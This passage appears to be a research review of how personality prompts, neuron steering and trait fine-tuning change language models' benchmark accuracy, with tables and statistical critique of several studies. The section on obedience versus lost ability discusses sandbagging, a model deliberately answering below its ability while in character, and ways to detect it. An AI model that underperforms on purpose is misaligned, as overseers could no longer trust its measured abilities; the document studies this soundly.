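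A prompt that sets one trait also changes traits it doesn't mention. The medium-Openness prompt moved GPT-4.1's Conscientiousness, Extraversion and Neuroticism to exactly 3.00 and its Agreeableness to 3.03. The simplest explanation is that the model chose "neither accurate nor inaccurate" for almost every statement on the questionnaire. MMLU questions have no such middle option, and the model's accuracy on them hardly changed.

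The medium prompt is still useful for comparison because it resembles the high and low prompts in length and form. The low Conscientiousness prompt lowers DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by only 0.3 points when the baseline is the medium prompt instead of no prompt.

| Model | Conscientiousness, no prompt | Conscientiousness, low prompt | MMLU shift from no prompt | MMLU shift from medium prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
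| GPT-4.1 | 4.05 | 1.10 | −16.8 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.88 | 1.02 | −8.0 | −6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.83 | 1.28 | −4.6 | −3.1 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.70 | 1.05 | −2.7 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.37 | 1.27 | −1.1 | −0.3 |

The questionnaire table for Llama-4 Maverick duplicates the one for Llama-3-70B, so the Maverick scores here come from the paper's table of effect sizes.

All five models ended up describing themselves as extremely unconscientious. GPT-4.1 lost 5.7 points of accuracy for each point its Conscientiousness score fell, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 0.5. If the trait affects accuracy, the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

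### The same self-report with and without the drop

The results for GPT-4.1 alone are even harder to reconcile with an effect of the trait on accuracy. Several prompts lowered the model's self-reported Conscientiousness, including prompts that set other traits and two that set three traits at once. Here they are in order of self-reported Conscientiousness.

| Prompt | Reported Conscientiousness | MMLU accuracy |
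|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 84.6 |
| Medium Conscientiousness | 3.00 | 84.4 |
| Low Extraversion | 2.65 | 84.4 |
| High Neuroticism | 2.38 | 84.4 |
| Low Conscientiousness, low Agreeableness, high Neuroticism | 2.07 | 84.1 |
| Low Conscientiousness, low Agreeableness, high Extraversion | 1.17 | 83.7 |
| Low Conscientiousness | 1.10 | 67.8 |

Accuracy stays within a point of the baseline while self-reported Conscientiousness falls by almost three points. Accuracy then drops by 16 points between two prompts with nearly identical self-reports. The pattern is similar but milder in Llama-3-70B. Its self-reported Conscientiousness was about the same under all three prompts, but its accuracy fell by 8.0 points under the prompt for low Conscientiousness alone and by only 2.9 and 3.3 points under the two combined prompts.

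GPT-4.1 still acted in character on other tests under the combined prompts, so the extra adjectives had not simply overridden "lazy" and "careless". When the researchers challenged its answers to a set of factual questions, it changed them 9.5% of the time with no personality prompt, 98.8% under low Conscientiousness, and 82% and 89% under the combined prompts. Its first answers to those questions were also 13 to 17 points less accurate under all three personality prompts. So whether accuracy falls depends on the test and on the rest of the prompt, and the self-reported trait score doesn't predict it.

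### Obedience or lost ability?

The low-Conscientiousness prompt is an instruction to respond as a lazy, negligent and careless person would. Such a person would get some exam questions wrong, so a model that can answer the questions correctly might still get some wrong because it is following the instruction.

A small amount of this would be enough. Suppose GPT-4.1 picked an option at random on a share $s$ of the questions and answered the rest as usual. Its score would be

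$$(1-s)\times 84.6 + s \times 25 = 67.8,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.28$. If it deliberately chose a wrong option, or replied with something like "who cares" that the software couldn't score, 20% of the questions would suffice.

Fitz and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, writing that "smarter models are better actors", meaning that more capable models are better at understanding a described personality and behaving accordingly. They also warn that low Conscientiousness might cause sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability. As an alternative, they propose that large models depend on learned habits of self-regulation, which the prompt switches off.

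DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 Maverick had the highest baseline MMLU scores and lost the least accuracy under low-Conscientiousness prompts, which fits poorly with the idea that more capable models are better at playing an assigned personality. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), which had models judge how relevant documents are to a search, gives that idea some support. A high-Conscientiousness prompt improved the judgments of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on all three datasets but gave Llama-3-8B little or no benefit. Meticulousness helps more in applying a detailed grading rubric than in recalling a fact, which may be why the same kind of prompt didn't help on MMLU.

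GPT-4.1 may have been playing a role when it answered moral questions. In the commonsense part of the ETHICS benchmark, the model judges whether a described action is clearly wrong, so guessing gets about half the questions right. When prompted to be low in Conscientiousness, GPT-4.1 fell from 71.4% to 38.7%. A model that had lost the ability to tell right from wrong should score about 50%. To score well below that, it has to identify the right answer at least some of the time and give the other one, unless the software counted many unreadable replies as errors.

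The low-Openness results are hard to explain as simple obedience to the prompt. The prompt's adjectives include "unintelligent", "unanalytical", "unreflective" and "uninquisitive", so it describes poor reasoning even more directly than the careless prompt does, yet GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. One possible reason is that "careless" and "negligent" describe how to do a task, while "unintelligent" is one of twelve adjectives that mostly concern taste and curiosity. The other models lost more accuracy, with Llama-3-70B falling 5.4 points and Llama-4 Maverick 3.0, its biggest drop in the experiment. Since the prompt describes low ability as well as low Openness, these losses can't count as effects of Openness.

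A trait prompt doesn't need the ability words. In Kao and Volkova's *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting* (2026), the prompt is "You have Low Openness to Experience". The researchers ran it 100 times on each of six small or older models and looked at individual questionnaire items. GPT-4o mini did not reject the statement "Am quick to understand things" in 98% of runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in all of them and Llama 3.2 in 89%. These models accepted the low-Openness label but usually didn't describe themselves as slow. Kao and Volkova didn't measure accuracy, but running MMLU with their one-line prompt would show how much of the low-Openness effect depends on "unintelligent" and the words around it.

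In the notation from the first section, an instruction to do the exam badly belongs in $c$, the part of the accuracy shift that doesn't pass through the trait. One could object that low Conscientiousness in a language model can only mean acting carelessly, so a model that skips the work on request has the trait for as long as the prompt lasts. But a trait is supposed to show up across situations. GPT-4.1's self-reports showed the same extreme carelessness under two prompts, but its MMLU performance showed it under only one.

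### How to tell acting from impairment

A researcher could have the model answer in character, then tell it in the same conversation to drop the character and answer again. If the model was only acting, its accuracy should return to the baseline at once. The comparison also needs a group in which the model stays in character and answers again, because a second request might change the answers by itself. GPT-4.1 changed nearly every answer when challenged under the low-Conscientiousness prompt.

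The prompt could also limit the description to style, by telling the model to write like a careless person but choose the correct answer. If accuracy recovers while the questionnaire answers stay the same, the original instruction caused the loss. The pattern of errors would also help, because lost ability should lower accuracy most on questions the model can only just manage, while a model acting careless can also miss questions it otherwise always gets right.

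Reasoning models give more direct evidence of whether a model could have solved a problem it got wrong, because they write out their work. If the reasoning reaches the correct answer and the model then gives a wrong one in character, it had the ability. If the reasoning is shorter or skips its usual checks, the prompt has changed how the model works through the problem. If the correct solution never appears in the reasoning, the model may still have been able to find it, because models can solve some problems without writing down the steps.

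### Other Big Five prompts

In *The Power of Personality*, Duan, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested all 32 combinations of high and low settings for the five traits, and described each setting with questionnaire statements such as "Rarely get irritated". Testing every combination makes it possible to separate the effects of individual traits, which PTCBench's ten situations mixed together. The exams were MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and two sets of science questions.

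Accuracy was higher with high Conscientiousness and high Openness and lower with high Neuroticism. It was also lower with low Agreeableness, but Duan and colleagues explain that disagreeable agents "tend to resist answering questions". A refusal counts as an error, so the Agreeableness correlation partly measures willingness to answer. They say the Conscientiousness result fits psychological research, but Anglim and colleagues found that Conscientiousness has almost no correlation with intelligence in people. The result would also fit models following descriptions of diligent and sloppy people.

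Some trait prompts explicitly instruct the model to answer differently. *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (2025) asks models how one statement bears on the truth of another, and tells them to "respond just like a person who has this personality" and to pick the first answer they think of. It aims to reproduce the spread of answers that people give, so a wrong answer can serve that aim.

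### Reasoning about what other people believe

An older experiment, *PHAnToM* by Tan, Yeo and colleagues (2024), tested trait prompts on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. In each item, several characters have a conversation and one of them misses part of it. The model has to say who has access to a piece of information, who could answer a question about it, and what the absent character believes. The prompts began "Imagine you are someone that fits this description" and described one of eight traits: the Big Five, each set high, and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain).

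Machiavellianism produced the largest single change. The table shows how much each model's score changed from its score without a trait prompt. The first two tasks use the F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, and the third uses accuracy.

| Model | Who has the information | Who could answer | What the character believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +6.3 | −33.0 | +4.1 |
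| Mistral 7B | −0.2 | −9.1 | +2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | +5.0 | −3.1 | +6.2 |
| Falcon 7B | +0.9 | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | −0.6 | +1.7 | 0.0 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that Machiavellianism and psychopathy lower scores on all tasks, but in their table both traits raised the scores of Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 on the belief task. They also write that Agreeableness raised GPT-3.5's score by 4.3 points on the task of judging who could answer a question, but the table lists a 4.3-point fall. If Machiavellianism weakened a general ability to understand other minds, scores on all three tasks should fall together. A prompt that instead made Llama 2 say "no" more often, for example, could raise its score on one yes-or-no task and lower it on the other.

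They also repeated the Big Five tests on Mistral with another team's trait descriptions, and the scores differed by at most 1.6 points. Rewording therefore can't explain the 33-point drop, but it could account for the many Big Five shifts smaller than 1.6 points.

### Opposite prompts, same direction

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) is a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types by their preferences on four scales. One scale runs from Thinking, which favours logic and consistency, to Feeling, which favours empathy and personal values. If a trait prompt affects reasoning accuracy because of the trait it sets, Thinking and Feeling prompts should affect accuracy differently.

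In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a Thinking prompt and a Feeling prompt on three small models, none of them a reasoning model. The Thinking prompt told the model to make decisions using "objective logic and consistency", and the Feeling prompt told it to use "empathy and personal values". Unlike the adjective prompts, both also told the model to apply the preference silently and follow the task's output format. On an MBTI questionnaire, the models chose the Feeling answer 87 to 96% of the time under the Feeling prompt and 2 to 9% under the Thinking prompt.

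The exams were ARC-Easy (school science), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Prompt | ARC-Easy | BoolQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 82.25 | 73.50 | 79.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Thinking | 78.55 | 72.70 | 77.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Feeling | 76.60 | 73.70 | 77.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 89.00 | 79.60 | 11.77 |
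| Qwen2.5 3B | Thinking | 87.05 | 79.25 | 11.46 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Feeling | 87.00 | 79.35 | 11.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 91.35 | 86.10 | 15.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Thinking | 90.50 | 82.05 | 15.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Feeling | 90.00 | 82.25 | 15.31 |

Both prompts slightly lowered ARC-Easy accuracy in all three models, and both lowered Qwen2.5 7B's BoolQ accuracy by about 4 points. Switching between the Thinking and Feeling prompts almost completely reversed the self-report but changed accuracy by at most 2 points anywhere in the table, and usually by less than half a point. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the models towards one preference and used no personality prompt, ARC-Easy accuracy barely changed.

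The mathematics results are the least reliable. The Qwen models scored only 11 to 16% on school problems, which is far too low for them, so the scoring probably missed most of their correct answers. The software marked a Llama reply correct if any number in it matched the right answer, which would hide some mistakes.

Other MBTI studies give less evidence about accuracy. *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (2025) reports that Introversion prompts are associated with more thoughtful problem-solving, but this is a finding about reasoning style, not accuracy. *ChargeBD* (2026) tested all 16 types on 500 energy-storage research tasks and found that they had different strengths. It attributes these differences to the prompt templates and draws no conclusions about personality types.

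## Does changing traits inside the model give a cleaner test?

A prompt that describes a careless person is also an instruction to answer carelessly, so it can't separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the instruction. Some researchers change the model itself instead, either by adjusting its activations as it runs or by training it further. These methods can change accuracy by 40 points or more. But in the largest experiment, high and low settings of the same trait moved accuracy in the same direction on two of the six benchmarks, which suggests a side effect of the method. A smaller difference between high and low settings remains, but the method may do more damage at one end of a trait than at the other.

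### Why bypass the prompt?

Activation steering gives the model no instruction to follow, and it may also disturb the other traits less. *Memory Inception* (2026) uses questionnaire answers from Llama 3.1 8B to compare how far different methods move the target trait and how far the other traits drift. A prompt for Openness raised the Openness score by 0.6, with a drift of 0.35. Steering raised it by only 0.3, but with a drift of 0.05.

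In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering changed Llama 3.3 70B's questionnaire answers, but other text in the prompt could easily override the effect. An exam question is also text in the prompt, so a trait that shows up on a questionnaire may be weaker or absent when the model does algebra.

### How neuron steering works

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used neuron-based trait induction, a method from Deng and colleagues. A neuron here is a single unit in one of the network's feed-forward layers.

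The researchers first find the neurons that respond to a trait. They run the model on text that expresses a high level of the trait and on text that expresses a low level, and record how often each neuron is active. Suppose a neuron is active 60% of the time on high-Extraversion text and 20% of the time on low-Extraversion text. The difference, $\delta$, is 0.4. If $\delta$ exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$, the researchers add the neuron to the positive set $\mathcal{N}^+$. Neurons with the opposite pattern form the negative set $\mathcal{N}^-$.

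The second step changes those neurons while the model answers questions. To raise the trait, the researchers suppress the neurons in $\mathcal{N}^-$ and increase the activation $h_i$ of each neuron in $\mathcal{N}^+$:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\, h_{\text{ref}}.$$

Here $h_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference activation and $\alpha$ is the steering strength, with $\alpha = 0$ giving the normal model. The low setting reverses the direction.

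The method selects neurons that respond differently to two collections of text, which may differ in more than personality. Extraverted text might have shorter sentences or more exclamation marks, for example, and steering would then push the model towards those as well.

Chen and colleagues tested eight small open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Four have 7 to 9 billion parameters and come from different families, including Qwen2.5. The other four are Qwen2.5 models of other sizes. The team ran each model without steering and under ten trait settings, high and low for each of the Big Five. They used six benchmarks, which were IFEval (following instructions), BBH and MuSR (reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics), and MMLU-Pro and GPQA (expert knowledge).

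Every condition used the same prompts and questions, and the models always chose the most probable next token, with no random sampling. Using the same questions avoids the main problem with PTCBench's exam data, where the runs with a cue apparently used only some of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that any change in performance is "exclusively attributable to the induced persona configuration". The design shows that steering caused the changes, but steering can disrupt a network in ways unrelated to personality. They also rely on earlier validation of the method and publish no questionnaire scores, so readers can't tell how strongly each trait changed in each model.

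### Opposite settings, same direction

Averaged over the four models of similar size, all ten settings raised IFEval scores, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, and lowered BBH scores. The largest BBH drop was 39.5 points, under low Extraversion. BBH accuracy fell in all 40 combinations of model and setting, while IFEval scores rose in about 39 of them, based on the consistency figure.

If the trait were responsible for changes in reasoning accuracy, high and low settings should have opposite effects. They do when researchers measure personality. In *The Steerable Self*, adding activations to small Llama models made them express more or less of a trait depending on the direction, and stronger steering had a larger effect.

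In the formula from the first section, $\Delta = ab + c$, the change in the trait, $a$, is positive under the high setting and negative under the low one, so the effect that passes through the trait, $ab$, can't be negative in both. If accuracy falls in both, the remaining effect, $c$, must be negative in at least one of them. In that setting, steering lowers BBH accuracy by some route other than the trait.

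This assumes that increasing a trait either consistently raises or consistently lowers scores. If scores instead peaked or bottomed out at a middle level of each trait, the unsteered models would have to be near the best level of all five traits for BBH and near the worst level of all five for IFEval to explain these results. A general side effect of steering is much more likely.

The IFEval gains may partly come from a faulty baseline. Without steering, LLaMA-3-8B scored 39.9%, but Shen and colleagues measured 78.5% for the same model in the StressPrompt experiment. IFEval has both strict and lenient scoring rules, which could account for some of the gap. Still, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.4% and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 44.6%, although larger models usually follow instructions better. If a fault in the setup, such as a missing chat format, was hiding correct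 behaviour, any steering that changed the style of the replies might have recovered some of it.

### What the polarity gap can and can't remove

Comparing each setting with the unsteered model mixes the effect of the trait with the side effects of steering. The polarity gap, accuracy under the high setting minus accuracy under the low one, is a better measure because it removes whatever the two settings share. With subscripts for high and low, it is

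$$\text{Gap} = (a_H - a_L)\,b + (c_H - c_L).$$

If steering does equal damage in both directions, $c_H - c_L$ is zero and only the trait's effect remains. The table shows the gaps Chen and colleagues report, in percentage points, averaged over models and benchmarks. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the gap had the same sign as the average.

| Trait | Average gap | Average size, ignoring sign | Same sign as average |
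|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +11.2 | 12.0 | 90.5% |
| Extraversion | +10.4 | 11.7 | 90.5% |
| Agreeableness | +6.5 | 8.1 | 73.8% |
| Conscientiousness | +5.8 | 6.3 | 88.1% |
| Neuroticism | −1.9 | 4.0 | 57.1% |

All five percentages match whole numbers of comparisons out of 42, such as 38 of 42 for Openness. Eight models and six benchmarks would give 48 comparisons, so the table probably leaves out one model.

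A positive gap can appear even when both settings lower accuracy, as happened on BBH, where low Openness lowered it more than high Openness did. The gap may also reflect unequal damage to the network. The positive and negative sets can contain different numbers of neurons, so steering in one direction may disrupt the network more. Chat models also usually describe themselves as open, conscientious, agreeable and calm, so pushing them towards the opposite traits may take them further from their normal behaviour. That would produce positive gaps for Openness, Conscientiousness and Agreeableness and a negative gap for Neuroticism, even if none of the traits affected reasoning. Steering the same number of randomly chosen neurons equally hard would show how much damage to expect from the intervention alone, but Chen and colleagues report no such control.

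The effects on reasoning also faded in the largest model. Among the Qwen models, the changes on BBH and GSM8K were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models reason more robustly. The smallest models had little accuracy to lose, since the 0.5-billion-parameter version got only 11.7% on BBH without steering, but that can't explain why the effects shrank between 7 and 14 billion. The steering may have been too weak to change the 14-billion-parameter model's personality much, and a questionnaire would have shown whether it was. Either way, the large effects in the smaller models are a poor guide to how steering would affect today's leading models.

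### Does the pattern match people?

Chen and colleagues compared the direction of the gaps with predictions from psychology, such as better performance with high Openness and with low Neuroticism. They report 14 matches in 19 comparisons, or 73.7%. If each comparison were a fair coin flip, the chance of at least 14 matches would be

$$\sum_{k=14}^{19}\binom{19}{k}\frac{1}{2^{19}} \approx 0.032.$$

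That is about 3%, but the comparisons aren't independent. They use the same models and the same steering method, and most of the predictions favour the high setting. If low settings generally do more damage, those predictions will succeed together, whatever the reason for the damage.

Neuroticism is a more informative test because the prediction favours the low setting. The low setting did better in 24 of the 42 comparisons. If both settings were equally likely to do better in each comparison, a result at least that high would occur about 22% of the time.

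The counts are also inconsistent. Chen and colleagues report 87.5% agreement for both Openness and Conscientiousness, and describe the Openness figure as seven of eight benchmarks, although they tested only six. If Conscientiousness also matched on seven of eight, the two traits would account for all 14 matches, leaving none for Neuroticism, for which they report 57.1% agreement. They also cite Anglim and colleagues for a correlation of about 0.35 between Openness and intelligence, but Anglim and colleagues found 0.17.

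### A routing method that gets several tries

Chen and colleagues propose using the steering effects by choosing trait settings separately for each question. They set aside a tenth of each benchmark and kept the rest as a record of how LLaMA-3-8B performed under each setting. For each new question, their method finds the most similar question in the record and recommends every setting under which the model answered that one correctly.

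| Benchmark | No steering | Best fixed setting | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 30.13 | 41.96 | 52.27 |
| BBH | 63.40 | 63.40 | 62.06 |
| MuSR | 54.10 | 54.10 | 78.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.55 | 36.67 | 43.14 |
| IFEval | 39.93 | 62.48 | 62.96 |
| GSM8K | 72.18 | 72.18 | 67.17 |

On BBH, MuSR and GSM8K, the best fixed setting scored the same as the unsteered model. Apparently none of the ten trait settings improved LLaMA-3-8B on these three tests, and Chen and colleagues counted the unsteered model as the best setting. On MMLU-Pro, the best setting added only 0.12 points.

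The higher routing scores aren't comparable to ordinary accuracies, because a question counts as correct if at least one recommended setting answers it correctly, and the method often recommends several. On GPQA, where questions have four options, three settings that each guessed at random would include a correct answer $1 - 0.75^3 = 58\%$ of the time, more than the 52% that routing achieved. Someone using the method would still have to work out which of the recommended settings' answers was right.

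### Training traits into the weights

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-CHAT*, instilled traits through further training. They began with 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with the authors' Big Five scores. For each trait, they trained a small model to write like people at the high or low end. These five models then influenced LLaMA-3-70B as it wrote replies in 10,000 social situations. Before each word piece, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and Li and colleagues combined the two models' scores:

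$$z_{\text{combined}} = z_{\text{base}} + 0.5\,z_{\text{trait}}.$$

This produced 100,000 replies, 10,000 for each end of each trait. In one example, a friend asks how someone is feeling after a stressful episode. The high-Conscientiousness reply suggests reviewing what happened so they can avoid it in future, and the low-Conscientiousness reply suggests getting a drink.

Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B and LLaMA-3-70B on the replies in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the replies. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favour a reply with the desired level of the trait over one with the opposite level. For comparison, they tested the original models with a one-line trait prompt.

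During the tests, the trained models still received a prompt line naming the trait and its level, so a "low Conscientiousness" model could have been following an instruction to act carelessly.

The next table compares the polarity gaps for LLaMA-3-70B, calculated from its average accuracy across five areas of reasoning, with the gaps from neuron steering.

| Trait | Prompt | SFT | DPO | Neuron steering |
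|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.3 | +1.6 | −1.7 | +11.2 |
| Conscientiousness | +6.0 | +4.0 | +10.9 | +5.8 |
| Extraversion | +1.2 | −1.1 | −12.7 | +10.4 |
| Agreeableness | +3.1 | +3.2 | −1.6 | +6.5 |
| Neuroticism | −12.7 | −2.5 | −20.6 | −1.9 |

Calculated from the published standard errors, the sampling error of an SFT gap is about 0.7 points if the two runs are independent. The SFT gaps for Conscientiousness, Agreeableness and Neuroticism are well above that, but this estimate doesn't include how much the results would vary if Li and colleagues repeated the training.

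Only Conscientiousness and Neuroticism have the same sign in all four columns. The signs for Extraversion conflict. Chen and colleagues expected high Extraversion to help on some tasks, while Li and colleagues expected it to hurt reasoning. Both teams cite research on people and describe their results as broadly consistent with it. Anglim and colleagues found almost no correlation between Extraversion and intelligence.

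### Neuroticism reverses in the smaller model

Li and colleagues acknowledge that Neuroticism doesn't follow the expected pattern in LLaMA-3-8B. The reversal is largest on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The table shows the self-reported IPIP-NEO trait score and GSM8K accuracy under each setting. Without a trait setting, the 70B model scored 80.6% and the 8B model 64.7%.

| Model | Method | Neuroticism score, high setting | Neuroticism score, low setting | GSM8K, high setting | GSM8K, low setting |
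|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Prompt | 4.9 | 1.7 | 26.0 | 89.4 |
| 70B | SFT | 4.9 | 1.2 | 76.0 | 87.3 |
| 70B | DPO | 5.0 | 1.1 | 15.2 | 91.0 |
| 8B | Prompt | 4.2 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 31.9 |
| 8B | SFT | 4.3 | 2.0 | 20.1 | 53.3 |
| 8B | DPO | 3.8 | 3.7 | 71.9 | 3.0 |

After DPO, the 70B model answered almost no math problems correctly with high Neuroticism, and the 8B model answered almost none correctly with low Neuroticism. The 8B model's trait scores were nearly identical under the two settings, yet its accuracy differed by 69 points. Its scores on a shorter questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, did differ (3.5 and 1.1). In the 70B model, all three methods produced about the same self-report under the high setting, but accuracy ranged from 15% to 76%.

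A score of 3% from a model that normally gets 65% suggests a problem with the format of its answers, since the GSM8K scoring counted only exact matches. The two programming tests support this explanation, because a model that had lost the ability to program would have failed both. After DPO for low Extraversion, the 8B model's score fell from 60.4% to 0% on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, but only from 54.6% to 51.4% on MBPP, a similar set.

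Format may also explain why SFT seemed to improve the 70B model. Its overall accuracy rose from 54.5% to 59.6%, averaged over the ten trait settings. About 4.9 of those 5.1 points come from one test of everyday knowledge, CommonsenseQA, where the model scored 27.0% before SFT and between 66.0% and 79.1% after. The 8B model scored 51.8% on that test before SFT, so the 70B model's low score is unlikely to reflect its actual ability. Training on short replies may just have made its answers easier to score.

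Li and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on similar replies with no particular trait, so their results can't show how much of any change comes from the training itself. The polarity gap removes some of that effect, but it still includes any breakdown in answer format that occurs at only one end of a trait. Conscientiousness is the best candidate for a real effect, since high settings also did better than low ones on most benchmarks in the trained 8B models. Even there, the models may have been obeying the trait line in the prompt.

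### One trait, three methods

*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of inducing the same traits in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. The first put examples of trait-typical replies in the prompt. The second fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The third steered the model with a vector, the difference between its average activations on high-trait and low-trait replies.

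The table shows how much MMLU accuracy changed, in percentage points, when each trait was set high. The main results include no steering scores for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Model | Method | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Examples | −6 | −7 | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fine-tuning | 0 | −13 | −15 | −9 | +1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Steering | −14 | −45 | −25 | −3 | −43 |
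| LLaMA-3-8B | Examples | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Fine-tuning | −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

With examples in the prompt, Gemma lost 6 to 8 points whichever trait the researchers chose. On GAIA, a test of practical, multi-step assistant tasks, the same prompts raised its accuracy by 6 to 9 points for all five traits. These shifts probably come from the long block of examples. Handa and colleagues could have checked this with examples that express no trait.

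The contrast between methods is clearest for Conscientiousness. Steering lowered Gemma's accuracy by 43 points, while fine-tuning left it about the same. Yet fine-tuning induced the trait more strongly, raising a classifier's trait score by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for steering. If high Conscientiousness itself lowered accuracy, fine-tuning should have lowered it more than steering did.

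A 45-point fall is probably too large to be explained by lost knowledge. In the experiment by Fitz and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, which is about four times the size of Gemma-2-2B, scored 63.5% on MMLU without a personality prompt. Gemma is unlikely to have started above 70%, so a 45-point drop would leave it below the 25% expected from guessing. The steered model must often have failed to give a usable answer, or systematically chosen wrong ones.

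Handa and colleagues attribute the larger losses under steering to deeper disruption of the model's representations, which is close to saying that steering damages the model generally. They recommend in-context examples when preserving ability matters most, and say fine-tuning reduces accuracy more. But Gemma's average loss on MMLU is almost the same for both methods, 7.0 points with examples and 7.2 with fine-tuning. The published comparison has no low-trait settings, so readers can't calculate a polarity gap.

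### A control for the training itself

*Persona Cartography*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, includes a kind of control that the other three lack. The researchers trained ten LoRA adapters, one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five trait. As the control, they trained an eleventh by the same procedure, but with a description telling the model not to vary on any trait. In Llama 3.1 8B, each trait adapter changed its target trait more than the other four. At normal strength, the trait adapters caused little or no loss on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

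When a user wrongly told the model that it had made a mistake, the control adapter changed how often the model apologised almost as much as the high-Agreeableness adapter did. A researcher who compared the Agreeableness adapter only with the original model would have credited nearly all of that change to Agreeableness.

The researchers also applied five adapters together, one for each trait, at random strengths. MMLU accuracy tended to fall as the combined strength increased, but the size of the loss depended on the adapters and was hard to predict. At moderate strengths, an adapter could change the model's personality with little effect on its exam scores, but large enough changes to the weights lowered accuracy across many mixtures of traits.

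## Do personas that name no trait change accuracy as well?

Prompts that give a model a job, a name or a favourite colour can also change its accuracy, although they don't mention personality. In a 2025 test of nine models, adding a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy on some tasks by up to almost 30 percentage points. By comparison, GPT-4.1 lost 17 points on MMLU when its prompt described it as careless. A change in accuracy after a divorce prompt could therefore have a cause other than personality.

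Giving a model a favourite colour should barely change its trait score, so in $\Delta = ab + c$, $a$ should be close to zero and nearly all of the effect on accuracy should come from $c$. Job titles are a less clean comparison, because a model told that it is an accountant might also describe itself as more conscientious. None of the studies below gave its models a personality questionnaire.

### Names and favourite colours

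*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contain 21,575 questions on facts, mathematics and logic. The study compared each model's accuracy without a persona with its accuracy after a line giving it one of twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") or one of six favourite colours ("Your favorite color is green").

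For each task, the researchers reported the result for the worst name and the worst colour. The share of tasks with a statistically significant effect ranged from 14%, for Qwen2.5-3B with colours, to 59%, for Llama-3.1-70B with colours and Llama-3.1-8B with names.

Choosing the worst result exaggerates the effect. Suppose the names do nothing, and each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop by accident. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one of the twelve names shows such a drop is

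$$1 - 0.975^{12} \approx 0.26.$$

For six colours it is about 14%. Chance could therefore explain the lowest published share but not the highest. It can't explain a 30-point drop either, because the standard error of a difference is only about 5 points even on the smallest task, a set of 200 logic puzzles. In a regression across all models and tasks, names and colours also lowered accuracy.

Some of the large drops may come from the format of the replies, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues used text patterns to find the answers.

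On 3 to 14% of tasks, depending on the model, accuracy was significantly higher with every name, or with every colour, than with no persona. If all the alternatives help, the content of the persona line can't matter much. Similarly, in PTCBench, average accuracy on AGIEval was above the default under all ten situations.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also told the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their answers. This made the two largest models less sensitive to names and colours but didn't help the smaller ones.

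### Do expert roles help?

Users often tell a chatbot it is an expert, and guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages this, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. In the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But Gemma-2-27B got significantly worse on 22% of tasks, and improved on half as many, when its persona was a specialist in the exact topic of the question.

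The content of the role had a small average effect. Each of the five steps up in education, from "uneducated" to a graduate degree, raised accuracy by 0.7 points, or 3.5 points in total. Each step up in expertise, from an unrelated field to a related one and then to the right one, added 0.2 points.

An older study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023), found equally little benefit. It tested 162 roles, from family members to occupations, on 2,410 MMLU questions with four model families. No role was significantly better than having no role, and some were worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question scored about 0.4 points higher than other roles.

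They also calculated how well each model would do if someone could choose the best of the 162 roles for every question. These scores were much higher, but none of their methods for predicting the best role came close, and most were barely better than choosing at random. As with the routing method of Chen and colleagues, the scores are high partly because each question gets so many attempts.

### Longer personas and recalled facts

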